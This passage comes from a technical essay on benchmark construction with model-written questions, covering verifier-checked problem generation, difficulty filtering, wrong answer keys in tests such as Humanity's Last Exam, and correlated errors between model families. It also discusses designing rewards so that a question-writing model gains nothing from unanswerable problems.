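Integration also suits this method. Differentiating a function follows mechanical rules, while integrating one often takes some insight. An author can start with ln(√x + 1), differentiate it to get 1/(2(x + √x)), and ask the solver to integrate the result. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-billion-parameter model to write problems this way. A computer algebra program checked each problem by differentiating the proposed answer.

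Lai and colleagues trained a second copy of the same small model as the solver, which made ten attempts at each problem. In the first round of training, 4.6% of the author's output consisted of valid problems that the solver failed every time. By the third round this had risen to 8.7%, even though the solver had also improved. These figures are similar to the 4.2% of programming problems in AutoCode, but here a program established solvability without expert help.

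Lai and colleagues gave 500 such problems from each round to larger models from the same family, and reported that the problems remained challenging for models with up to 32 billion parameters, eight times the size of the model that wrote them. However, the models may share weaknesses because one company trained them all. The average number of operations, variables and constants in an integral also rose from 24 to 44 over the three rounds, so some of the difficulty may come from long, messy algebra.

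### Why rewarding failure produces invalid problems

Lu and colleagues needed a document check because an author that earns its reward from the solver's failures can earn the most by writing questions with no answer. The same applies to mathematics, as an invented example shows:

| Problem | Solver's success rate | Reward for failure alone | Reward with a validity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and moderately hard | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
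| Valid and very hard | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No solution exists | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |

Lai and colleagues avoid paying for impossible problems by using the reward

R = V × (1 − A)

where A is the solver's success rate, and V is 1 if the checker accepts the problem and its answer, and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, the author first learned to write valid problems and only later hard ones. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, and the solver's success rate on them rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. Over the next 150 steps, validity reached 75.5% while the solver's success rate fell to 17.6%.

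R-Zero, an earlier system that Lai and colleagues use for comparison, uses the solver's most common answer as the answer key. This also discourages meaningless questions, because the solver's answers to them seldom match. But it again limits how hard the questions can be, since the key can be right only if the solver gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

Few subjects have a check as dependable as differentiation. For mathematics in general, Lai and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to judge problems while the author model was training, and GPT-5.4 to check the problems they later used to train the solver. Both judges are far stronger than the small author model, so it had outside help in this setting. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can accept subtle errors.

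### What requiring a correct solution does to difficulty

Requiring the author to supply a correct solution removes impossible problems, but it also removes sound problems that the author cannot solve. It would exclude all of the programming problems behind the 4.2% figure. How much the requirement limits difficulty depends on where the solution comes from. An author that creates a factoring problem by multiplying two primes already has the answer, so the problem can be harder than the author could solve. If the author has to work out the answer after writing the problem, the requirement restricts it to problems it can solve.

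The rule can also make authors cautious. In The Token Games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong solution to only 2.4% of its puzzles, but opponents solved 84% of the puzzles it wrote. Gemini 3 Flash attempted harder puzzles and got more than half of its own solutions wrong. Many of the mistakes were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a puzzle on an equation that Fermat posed in 1657, recalled the theory correctly, and then made an error in a long multiplication. An author that could run code before submitting would catch such errors and could attempt harder puzzles with less risk.

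Authors in the duels could see the results of earlier rounds, and they adjusted a little. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 74% in the last. Over the same rounds, the share of puzzles with a wrong solution rose from 22.5% to 27.7%, so writing harder puzzles also meant writing more invalid ones.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to problems that no program can check. Its method accepts an answer unless another model points out a specific error that is confirmed on examination. Someone who cannot follow a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step divides by zero.

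An author submits a question with its own answer. If the answering model finds a real fault in either, the question is dropped. Otherwise, the answering model gives its own answer, and the author looks for a mistake in it. Other models vote on each alleged mistake, and people decide when the vote is not unanimous. In the experiment, eight models each wrote one question on each of 44 mathematical topics, for a total of 352, and people spent about 90 hours on their rulings.

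The four strongest models always produced a valid question within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 did so on only 8 of the 44 topics. Yet when GPT-3.5 judged whether alleged mistakes were real, it agreed with the human judges 93.4% of the time. Checking one specific claim seems much easier than writing a sound question and answering it, though the agreement rate would be weaker evidence of this if most of the claims were obviously right or wrong.

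With this method, the critics' ability also limits how difficult the questions can be. A wrong answer counts as correct if no critic finds the mistake, so a question that is too hard for the critics can enter the test with a wrong answer key. Marro and colleagues accept this limit and define correctness only relative to the available critics.

Writing one valid question is also easier than designing a whole test. For *Introducing BenchBench*, a May 2026 post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan asked several leading models to design a benchmark that was practical to solve but that other models would fail. Models that failed received their results and tried again. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, with a task that involved calculating the total owed on a pile of travel expenses containing duplicates and cancelled receipts. The other models produced tests that were too easy or impossible.

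Strange Loop Canon reports that GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' tests, but that its own tests often turned into simple checklists. This fits the finding in MathDuels that solving and writing are partly separate skills, but contrasts with The Token Games, in which GPT-5.4 was by far the best author. A format that lets the author choose a solution first may suit GPT-5.4 better than an open-ended assignment. Strange Loop Canon gives no scores or sample sizes, so its result is only anecdotal.

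### When the generator's ability is the limit

Li and colleagues' claim holds best for questions of fact that a model writes from memory, since extra computation cannot supply a fact the model never learned. For reasoning problems that a model writes without help, the claim roughly describes what usually happens. Models occasionally write sound problems that they cannot solve, but somebody more capable has to separate these from the faulty ones. Models are poor at this themselves. Zhou and colleagues found that one model's ratings of problem quality correlated at only 0.07 with those of human experts, although two models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with each other. A builder who asks a second model to confirm the first model's choices may therefore get agreement without getting better problems.

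The claim fails when the author can start from a solution, or when a program can check an answer more easily than anyone can find it. The author's ability still matters in these cases. GPT-4o could have multiplied two primes like any other model, but three quarters of its solutions were wrong and it won almost no rounds. The method also needs problems that are easy to construct but hard to solve, such as factoring, integration and many programming tasks. It is less clear how an author would start from the answer to a question about a legal dispute or the causes of a war.

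A builder can tell which situation applies by giving the questions to a fresh copy of the generator, without the notes or tools used to write them. If the copy answers nearly all of them correctly, the test probably cannot distinguish between models that are stronger than the generator. If it gets many wrong, a program or an expert should confirm the answer key before anyone treats the failures as evidence of difficulty.

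## Keeping only the questions that models fail

A builder can also let the generator write freely and then use difficulty filtering, in which one or more models attempt every question and the builder keeps the ones they get wrong. AutoBencher's search applies a similar idea to whole topics. Filtering works the same way on human-written tests, which provide some of the best evidence about it.

The builder has to choose a filter model and how many attempts it gets at each question. A stronger model answers more of the pool, so it leaves a smaller and harder test. The number of attempts matters because a model may answer a question correctly one time and not the next. Suppose a filter model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 500. After one attempt at each, it will have failed about 300 questions, which become the test. If it then took that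 test, it would get about 170 right. Requiring four failures in a row would leave only about 31 questions, but the model would still have a 50% chance on nearly every one. The builder therefore has to run the filter model again to find out how it does on the finished test.

With several filter models, the builder also needs a rule for when they disagree. The strictest rule drops a question if any model answers it correctly. Looser rules allow one correct answer, or require only two of five models to fail. Finally, the builder has to decide whether to score the filter models on the finished test, where they are at a disadvantage because the questions were selected partly for their failures.

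### What filtering does to overlap

In the invented field of 1,000 facts, the generator knew 600, and model A knew 570 of those. If A filters the generator's questions, only the 30 facts that A lacks remain. Let K_F be the facts that the filter model knows, and K_G \ K_F the facts that the generator knows and the filter model does not. A test taker's expected score becomes

|(K_G \ K_F) ∩ K_T| / |K_G \ K_F|

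We now add model C, which its developer trained from A. It has learned 540 of the generator's facts, but only 5 of the remaining 30. Model B, which is unrelated to A, has learned 24 of those 30.

| Model | Score before filtering | Score after filtering with A |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 100% | 100% |
| A (filter model) | 95% | 0% |
| C (trained from A) | 90% | 17% |
| B | 80% | 80% |

C led B by 10 points before filtering and trails it by 63 afterwards, because C mostly lacks the same facts as A.

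Filtering has made the test harder, but the generator still gets full marks, and the test still has no questions about the 400 facts outside the generator's knowledge. If the generator wrote factual questions from memory and then served as the filter, in theory no questions would be left. In practice a few would survive, mainly because the generator failed to recall an answer or wrote a wrong answer key. The generator is a more useful filter when the questions come from documents, tools or a solution chosen in advance, because it can then answer a sound question incorrectly.

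In a position paper, *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that filtering also narrows what a test covers, because it can remove whole skills that the task requires but the filter model has already mastered. For example, if the filter model handles negation well, a filtered reading test will contain few questions that depend on negation, and a new model that misreads "not" will lose few marks.

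Bowman and Dahl also worry that this filtering rewards a new model for making different mistakes from the filter model, not only for making fewer. The questions that would expose the new model's mistakes may no longer be in the test. A developer could even aim for different mistakes by avoiding the filter model's training data. Bowman and Dahl conclude that being hard for current models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a test to be useful.

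The argument about coverage is strongest when people read the score as a measure of a whole skill, such as reading comprehension. It matters less if the builder only wants to find unsolved problems and has another test for ordinary cases. Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for contests that compare systems by how hard it is to find valid questions they get wrong, alongside a conventional test.

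### An early experiment with 18 filter models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a large experiment on the choice of filter model that is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers filtered four existing tests separately with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 on every filtered version. In two of the tests (MNLI and SNLI), a model judges how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first. The other two (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA) are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and needed training for each task.

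The filtering method, AFLite, is less direct than asking a model for its answers:

1. The filter model, after training on a small part of the task, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a different random part of the training data, try to predict the answers from those numbers.
3. The program removes the questions that enough of the classifiers get right.
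4. It repeats the process until a round removes few questions.

Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filter models generally made them harder still. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking changed from one filter to another, even setting aside each filter model's own result. Some of this was probably noise, since a few questions can move a model several places when every model scores between 35% and 45%. The effect on the filter model's own rank was more consistent. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, models usually dropped several places on the test they had filtered, and none rose. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against using the filter model's score to measure a test's difficulty.

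Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter model, the less these people agreed about the questions that remained. Those questions might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which.

A similar problem appeared when people wrote questions to make a particular model fail. On the parts of one such test (ANLI) written against RoBERTa-Large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance. Only two of the 18 models had been targets, so this evidence is more limited. The numbers from 2021 may not apply to current models, and builders usually filter questions for these using the models' actual answers. But any filter that keeps the questions a model fails will keep some because of that model's particular weaknesses and others because their labels are wrong.

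### How a few wrong keys can fill a test

A question with a wrong answer key looks hard, because even a model that knows the answer gets it "wrong". Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, of which 5% have a wrong key. The filter model gives the keyed answer to 95% of the 950 sound questions and matches the key on 10% of the 50 faulty ones. The builder keeps the questions on which its answer differs from the key:

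- 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 sound questions
- 50 × 0.90 = 45 faulty questions

Nearly half of the questions in the filtered test (45 out of 92.5) are faulty. A test taker that always gave the correct answer would score only about 51%, and the faulty questions would do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys in the pool, s the filter model's accuracy on sound questions, and m its chance of matching a wrong key. The faulty share after filtering is

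e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − s)]

The table shows how this changes for a pool of 1,000 when m is 10%.

| Wrong keys in the pool | Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 475 | 45 | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 47.5 | 45 | 49% |
| 5% | 99% | 9.5 | 45 | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 49.5 | 9 | 15% |

Even with 1% wrong keys, which would be a good result for most model-written tests, about 15% of the filtered test is faulty. To keep that share to about 5%, the original 1,000 questions could include only about three with wrong keys. The problem gets worse as filter models improve, because they remove more of the sound questions and leave most of the faulty ones. Filtering does the least damage when the original questions are hard.

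### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Academics and other specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). A question reached human reviewers only after several leading models had failed it. These models included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers then checked the questions but did not have to verify every answer in full.

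The same four models later scored below 10% in the table of results. Phan and colleagues point out that these scores are low by design, and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Several groups have since checked the answers. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds research agents, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the test and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

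The organisers' audits gave lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one expert's objection is enough to count, so part of the gap with FutureHouse depends on the threshold for counting an answer as disputed. Experts can also be wrong, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that the answer key is wrong. The organisers invited people to report errors through a bug bounty and started HLE-Rolling, a version of the test that they update.

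The formula shows how fairly careful contributors could have produced error rates like these. About 19% of attempts got past the models. If 3% of all attempts had a wrong key, and the models chose the keyed answer on one in ten of those, then wrong keys would make up about 15% of the questions that went to reviewers. This is only an illustration, because many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question, and there is no audit of the rejected attempts.

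In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later made a larger correction, combining expert review with repeated attempts by several strong models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not settle whether the question or answer was sound. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after correction. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

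| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
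| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the revised questions. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the revised questions make up about 26% of the total (7.8 / 29.9). The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. On the original versions of these questions, the models matched the answer key between 8% and 20% of the time. The 10% in the invented example is therefore plausible, although some revisions changed only the wording.

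The corrections narrowed some gaps between models but did not change their overall order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and on the revised questions alone GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Some of the improvement may come from the method. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors and proposed repairs, which could have moved some answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max, made by the company that ran the project, gained about as much as its competitors.

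### Filtering out questions that do not need the video

A filter can also target a specific fault. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow the movements of a person wearing a camera. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 3,928 multiple-choice questions from written descriptions of the videos. A model might guess many of the answers, such as which hand somebody used for a task, so Tashkovska and colleagues gave the questions without the videos to Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B. They removed every question for which at least two of the four models chose the keyed answer.

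The filter removed 1,801 questions, or 46%. It is better justified than selecting for difficulty in general, because a question that a model can answer without the video may not test what it should. But luck accounts for many of the removals. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random is right a quarter of the time, and at least two of four such models would be right on 26% of the questions. The filter removed 62% of the questions about posture, where guessing from the text was easiest, but only 31% of those about repeated events, not much more than the 26% expected from luck.

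Luck also affects scores on the remaining questions. If all four models guessed at random, each would have chosen the keyed answer on 14% of these questions, compared with 25% before filtering. Reporting the answers used for filtering as the score without video would therefore make the finished test look harder to guess than it is. Asking each model several times, with the options in a different order each time, would help separate questions that are easy to guess from those that two models got right by luck.

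Tashkovska and colleagues also describe the filter as a protection against bias, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is among the models they later score. The filter removes questions that Gemini and at least one other model can guess. However, if Gemini recognises its own phrasing of a correct answer and the other three models do not, the question stays because only one model answered correctly. Dropping every question that the generator answers correctly without the video would fix this, but it would also discard more valid questions that the generator guessed by chance.

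After filtering, a human reviewer watched the videos, deleted 596 of the remaining 2,127 questions (28%) and changed another 586. Tashkovska and colleagues reviewed only the questions that passed the filter, so it is unclear whether filtering increased the share of faulty ones. Five other people then answered the final set of 1,632 questions with unlimited time. Their answers matched the key 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.0% for the best model. Some of the remaining difficulty probably comes from information missing from the videos. People did worst at predicting the next action, which happens after the clip ends.

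### How a filter model affects its relatives

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar in 30 languages, provides recent evidence about model families. Professional linguists wrote sentences, some correct and some with an error, and models had to judge whether each one contained a mistake. While writing, the linguists could see which of five filter models misjudged a sentence. These were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1, and a sentence qualified if at least two of them misjudged it. Burkert and colleagues did not use the strongest models as filters, so that the test would not target those models' weaknesses.

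To measure the effect on each family, they scored all the models again on sentences that had qualified without that family's filter model. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. These are large changes on a test where the best score is 0.36. Filtering with Grok 4.1 Fast had also lowered the scores of its successors, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, although neither had helped to filter the sentences.

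Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, even though each company had a model on the panel. Their newer models may have had less in common with the ones that filtered the sentences, but the results don't establish this. Having a model from the same family on the panel does not by itself predict the effect, so test builders have to measure it for each family. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, more simply compares 15 models from families that took part in filtering with models from other families. This comparison is harder to interpret because the families may also differ in safety.

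The selected sentences were also hard for models not used in the filtering. The median model scored 0.19 on sentences that two of the five filter models had misjudged, 0.00 on those that three had misjudged, and −0.35 on those that four or five had misjudged. A negative score is worse than guessing. The models may make the same errors in judging grammar, as Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors would suggest, but wrong labels would produce the same pattern. Two other linguists checked each sentence, and about 17% of the candidates failed. The reviewers could see the author's explanation and each other's verdicts, so they may have agreed more readily than they would have alone.

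### How to filter with less damage

The builder should check the answer keys before filtering, at least with any available automatic method, such as running a program or comparing the key with its source. Expert review of the full pool may cost too much. In the first faulty-key example, an expert would check 1,000 questions before filtering but only about 92 afterwards. The finished test is equally accurate in both cases if the expert catches the same share of errors and deletes the faulty questions.

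Repairing keys after filtering can also leave questions in the test that the filter model answers correctly. The filter kept these questions only because the model's right answer didn't match a wrong key, so they no longer belong in the test once the key is corrected. The builder should run the filter again on every repaired question.

Questions that nearly every model fails deserve the closest check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed the multiple-choice questions that no more than one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys in one exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model could not see. A difficulty filter would have kept all of these questions, including the two with wrong answer keys.

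A model's confidence can also help identify errors in the answer key. On the revised questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after correction. This suggests that it had often been confident in answers that didn't match the old key.

Using a panel of models from several developers spreads the penalty across model families instead of placing it on one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used nine models from four families to estimate how difficult each question was, then removed one model at a time. The median change in difficulty ranged from almost nothing to the equivalent of moving a 50% chance of success to about 56%, depending on the model and the category of question. One unusual model can therefore still affect the difficulty estimates from a panel of nine.

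A mixed panel does not solve the problem of wrong keys, and requiring every model to fail can make it worse. Suppose four models each answer 95% of the sound questions in the faulty-key example correctly, and their failures are independent. If a question is kept only when all four fail, almost no sound questions remain, but about 33 of the 50 faulty ones do. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so more sound ones would remain, but the faulty share of the kept questions could still be higher than with one filter model. Phang and colleagues likewise expected that combining filter models would not stop the method from favouring questions on which people disagree.

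The builder should also set aside a random sample of the pool before filtering and score every model on it. Burkert and colleagues did something similar with 541 valid sentences that they had not used in the test.

| Model | Score on the unused sentences | Score on the filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
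| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

GPT-5.5 does well on the unused sentences, where it trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.04, compared with 0.18 on the filtered test. A reader who saw only the filtered test might conclude that GPT-5.5 can barely recognise a grammatical error. The unused sentences are easier than a random sample would be, because Burkert and colleagues chose only ones that had fooled at most one filter model. A random sample would represent the whole pool better, and it takes almost no extra work with model-written questions, since the generator has already written them.

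Filter models should not appear in the main ranking. Burkert and colleagues include theirs on the public leaderboard, where they rank near the bottom for grammar, with a warning that the linguists chose the sentences to make these models fail. A separate table would make the warning harder to miss, and could show each filter model's score on the random sample, where it has no such disadvantage.

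## Checking the answer key for mistakes the two models share

Filtering raises the proportion of wrong answer keys in a test. Those keys favor a model that shares the generator's mistake, because it gains the mark that a model with the right answer loses.

### How wrong keys change scores

The BenchMaker paper's formula for scores on a test with wrong keys assumes that every model is equally likely to match a wrong key. To drop that assumption, let s be the test taker's own chance of repeating the key's mistake on a wrongly keyed question. With e as the share of wrong keys and a as its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, adding the marks from both kinds of question gives a marked score of

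(1 − e)·a + e·s

In an invented example, 20% of the keys are wrong, and a model unrelated to the generator takes the test alongside it:

- Generator: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 88%
- Unrelated model: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 65%

The formula for the true score replaces s with t, the chance of a truly correct answer on a wrongly keyed question. If t is 10% for the generator and 70% for the unrelated model, each model truly answers 78% of all the questions correctly. The marked score differs from the true one by e(s − t), so it is 10 points too high for the generator and 13 points too low for the unrelated model.

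The generator's t is low because it got the wrongly keyed questions wrong when it wrote the key and will probably get most of them wrong again. Deleting these questions does not make the test fair, because it removes the ones the generator is most likely to get wrong. On the remaining questions, the generator would score 95% and the unrelated model 80%. Both would score 78% only if the keys were corrected.

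Real models can differ this much in s. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied tests in which a model picks the best of several responses. On questions whose keys they had identified as wrong, one reward model (a model trained to score responses) agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If 5% of a test's keys were wrong, that difference would raise the model's score by two percentage points relative to the others. The cause may be contamination or tuning to that particular test, so a high s doesn't by itself prove that a model shares the generator's beliefs.

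### A proof that models agree with their own keys

Yuan and colleagues, who estimate in *SILENCER* that wrong keys are the largest source of self-bias, also prove that models on average score higher on keys they wrote themselves. Suppose T models answer the same question, and p_i(y) is the probability that model i gives answer y. If every model is marked against its own key, the average score is

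E₁ = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_y p_i(y)²

If the key comes from a model j picked at random from the same T models, the average is

E₂ = (1/T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y p_i(y)·p_j(y)

Subtracting one from the other and collecting the terms into squares gives

E₁ − E₂ = (1/2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so E₁ is at least as large as E₂.

The proof assumes that a model writes the key the same way it would answer the question in a test, so the key and the answer are independent draws from the same probabilities. This assumption does not hold for a generator that has a document, a program or a solution chosen in advance. The formulas also do not include the correct answer, so the result is only about agreement. The difference is zero when all the models have the same probabilities, even if they are all wrong.

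The result also holds only on average. Suppose a question has two options, and model 1 picks the first 90% of the time and model 2 picks it 60% of the time. Model 2 agrees with its own key 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but with model 1's key 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). An inconsistent model can therefore do worse on its own key than on a more consistent model's key.

Kim and colleagues tried this with real models by using one model's answers as the key for the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, particularly if they came from the same company as that model. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers wherever the key was wrong.

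### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing among the wrong options. The factor that raised agreement most differed between the leaderboards. On the first, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than 5. On the second, having the same developer added nearly 7 points and the extra accuracy little more than 1.

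Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. They found that κ rose with accuracy.

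Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. Agreement was still modestly above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Allowing for tempting options matters for fairness because, if every model chooses the same one, s is high for all of them, and the wrong key makes the test less accurate without favouring any model.

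Among the strongest recent models, having different developers seems to do little to reduce shared mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that accuracy, when one model is wrong about a pair, each of the others is also wrong about it roughly 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. That is as high as the s of 60% used for the generator itself in the invented example. The estimate comes from only 400 pairs, and with two options, models that are both wrong always choose the same answer. Across all six leading models in the study, including three from Google, errors correlated at 0.42 between developers and 0.40 within Google.

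Other work finds a larger family effect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that results correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *HalluScore* (2026) reports overlaps of 62–67% in the questions on which related models invent facts, and less overlap for GPT-5. The lower figure for GPT-5 may not contradict the trend with ability, because a model that invents less has fewer errors to share, and the overlap figures do not correct for this.

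### What a second model catches

The simplest check is to have another model answer every question and to flag each disagreement with the key. Of 1,000 questions from the invented example, 200 have wrong keys, and the checker can be either a fresh copy of the generator or the unrelated model.

| Checker | Wrong keys flagged | Wrong keys missed | Correct keys flagged | Correct share of unflagged keys |
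|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the generator | 80 | 120 | 40 | 86% |
| Unrelated model | 190 | 10 | 160 | 98% |

The unrelated model is a far better checker even though it has no more knowledge. It also raises four times as many false alarms, so a person has to review the questions it flags. If the builder deleted them all instead, the checker's answers would match every remaining key, and it would score 100% if it took the test and repeated those answers.

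An s of 5% is also optimistic for a checker. If the checker errs on half the questions that the generator got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' data, its s is 30% and it misses 60 of the 200 wrong keys.

Asking the generator to check its own answers is worse than asking a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that errors on estimation questions correlated at 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and at 0.59 between attempts by different models. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When a model that had answered wrongly solved the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. When the models were shown their own wrong answers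 and asked whether they were correct, they accepted 71% of them. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own as when it was another model's.

Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. When a model's second answer differed from its first, they asked the model to identify a visible detail that would decide between the two, then look for that detail without being told which answer was which. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12% of the right ones. The method works only when the two answers differ, so it cannot catch mistakes that the model repeats.

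Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker helps by subtracting the share of all answers that are right from the share of accepted answers that are right. In the table above, this gain is about 6 points for the copy and 18 for the unrelated model. Across 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, checkers from a different family gave the largest gains, and models gained little from checking their own answers. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family.

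Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of small open models were nearly uncorrelated with those of leading models (0.07). But the small models were right on just 66% of the pairs, so as checkers they would flag many correct keys. Adding five of them to the six leading models produced a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

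### Comparing the ways of checking a key

Checks differ mainly in whether they bring in anything that the generator's own beliefs did not supply.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Keys that contradict the text | Errors in the text, and other answers that are equally correct |
| Executed code | Slips in calculation, code that does not run | A program that solves a different problem from the one stated |
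| Formal proof | Any invalid step in the reasoning | A formal statement that does not match the question |
| Panel of models | Mistakes that only some of the models make | Mistakes that they all make |
| Human experts | Mistakes that models share, missing assumptions | Experts' own errors, and whatever nobody sends them |

Checking an answer key against a source document can't catch errors in the document itself. Land and Bikel traced some wrong answer keys to older datasets whose errors later tests had copied unchanged. A false statement in a popular encyclopedia is a particular problem because models trained on the page may have learned it. If they repeat the error, checking their answer against the page will confirm it.

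Running code can expose mistakes that a second model would share. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the non-existent modules that models referred to in the Rust programming language came from more than one model, compared with 25% of their other inventions. A second model might accept a program that uses one of these modules, but the program should fail to compile. Running code gives less protection against a misread question. AutoCode required two programs to agree, but about 6% of its solutions were still wrong, perhaps because one model wrote both programs and could misread the problem the same way twice.

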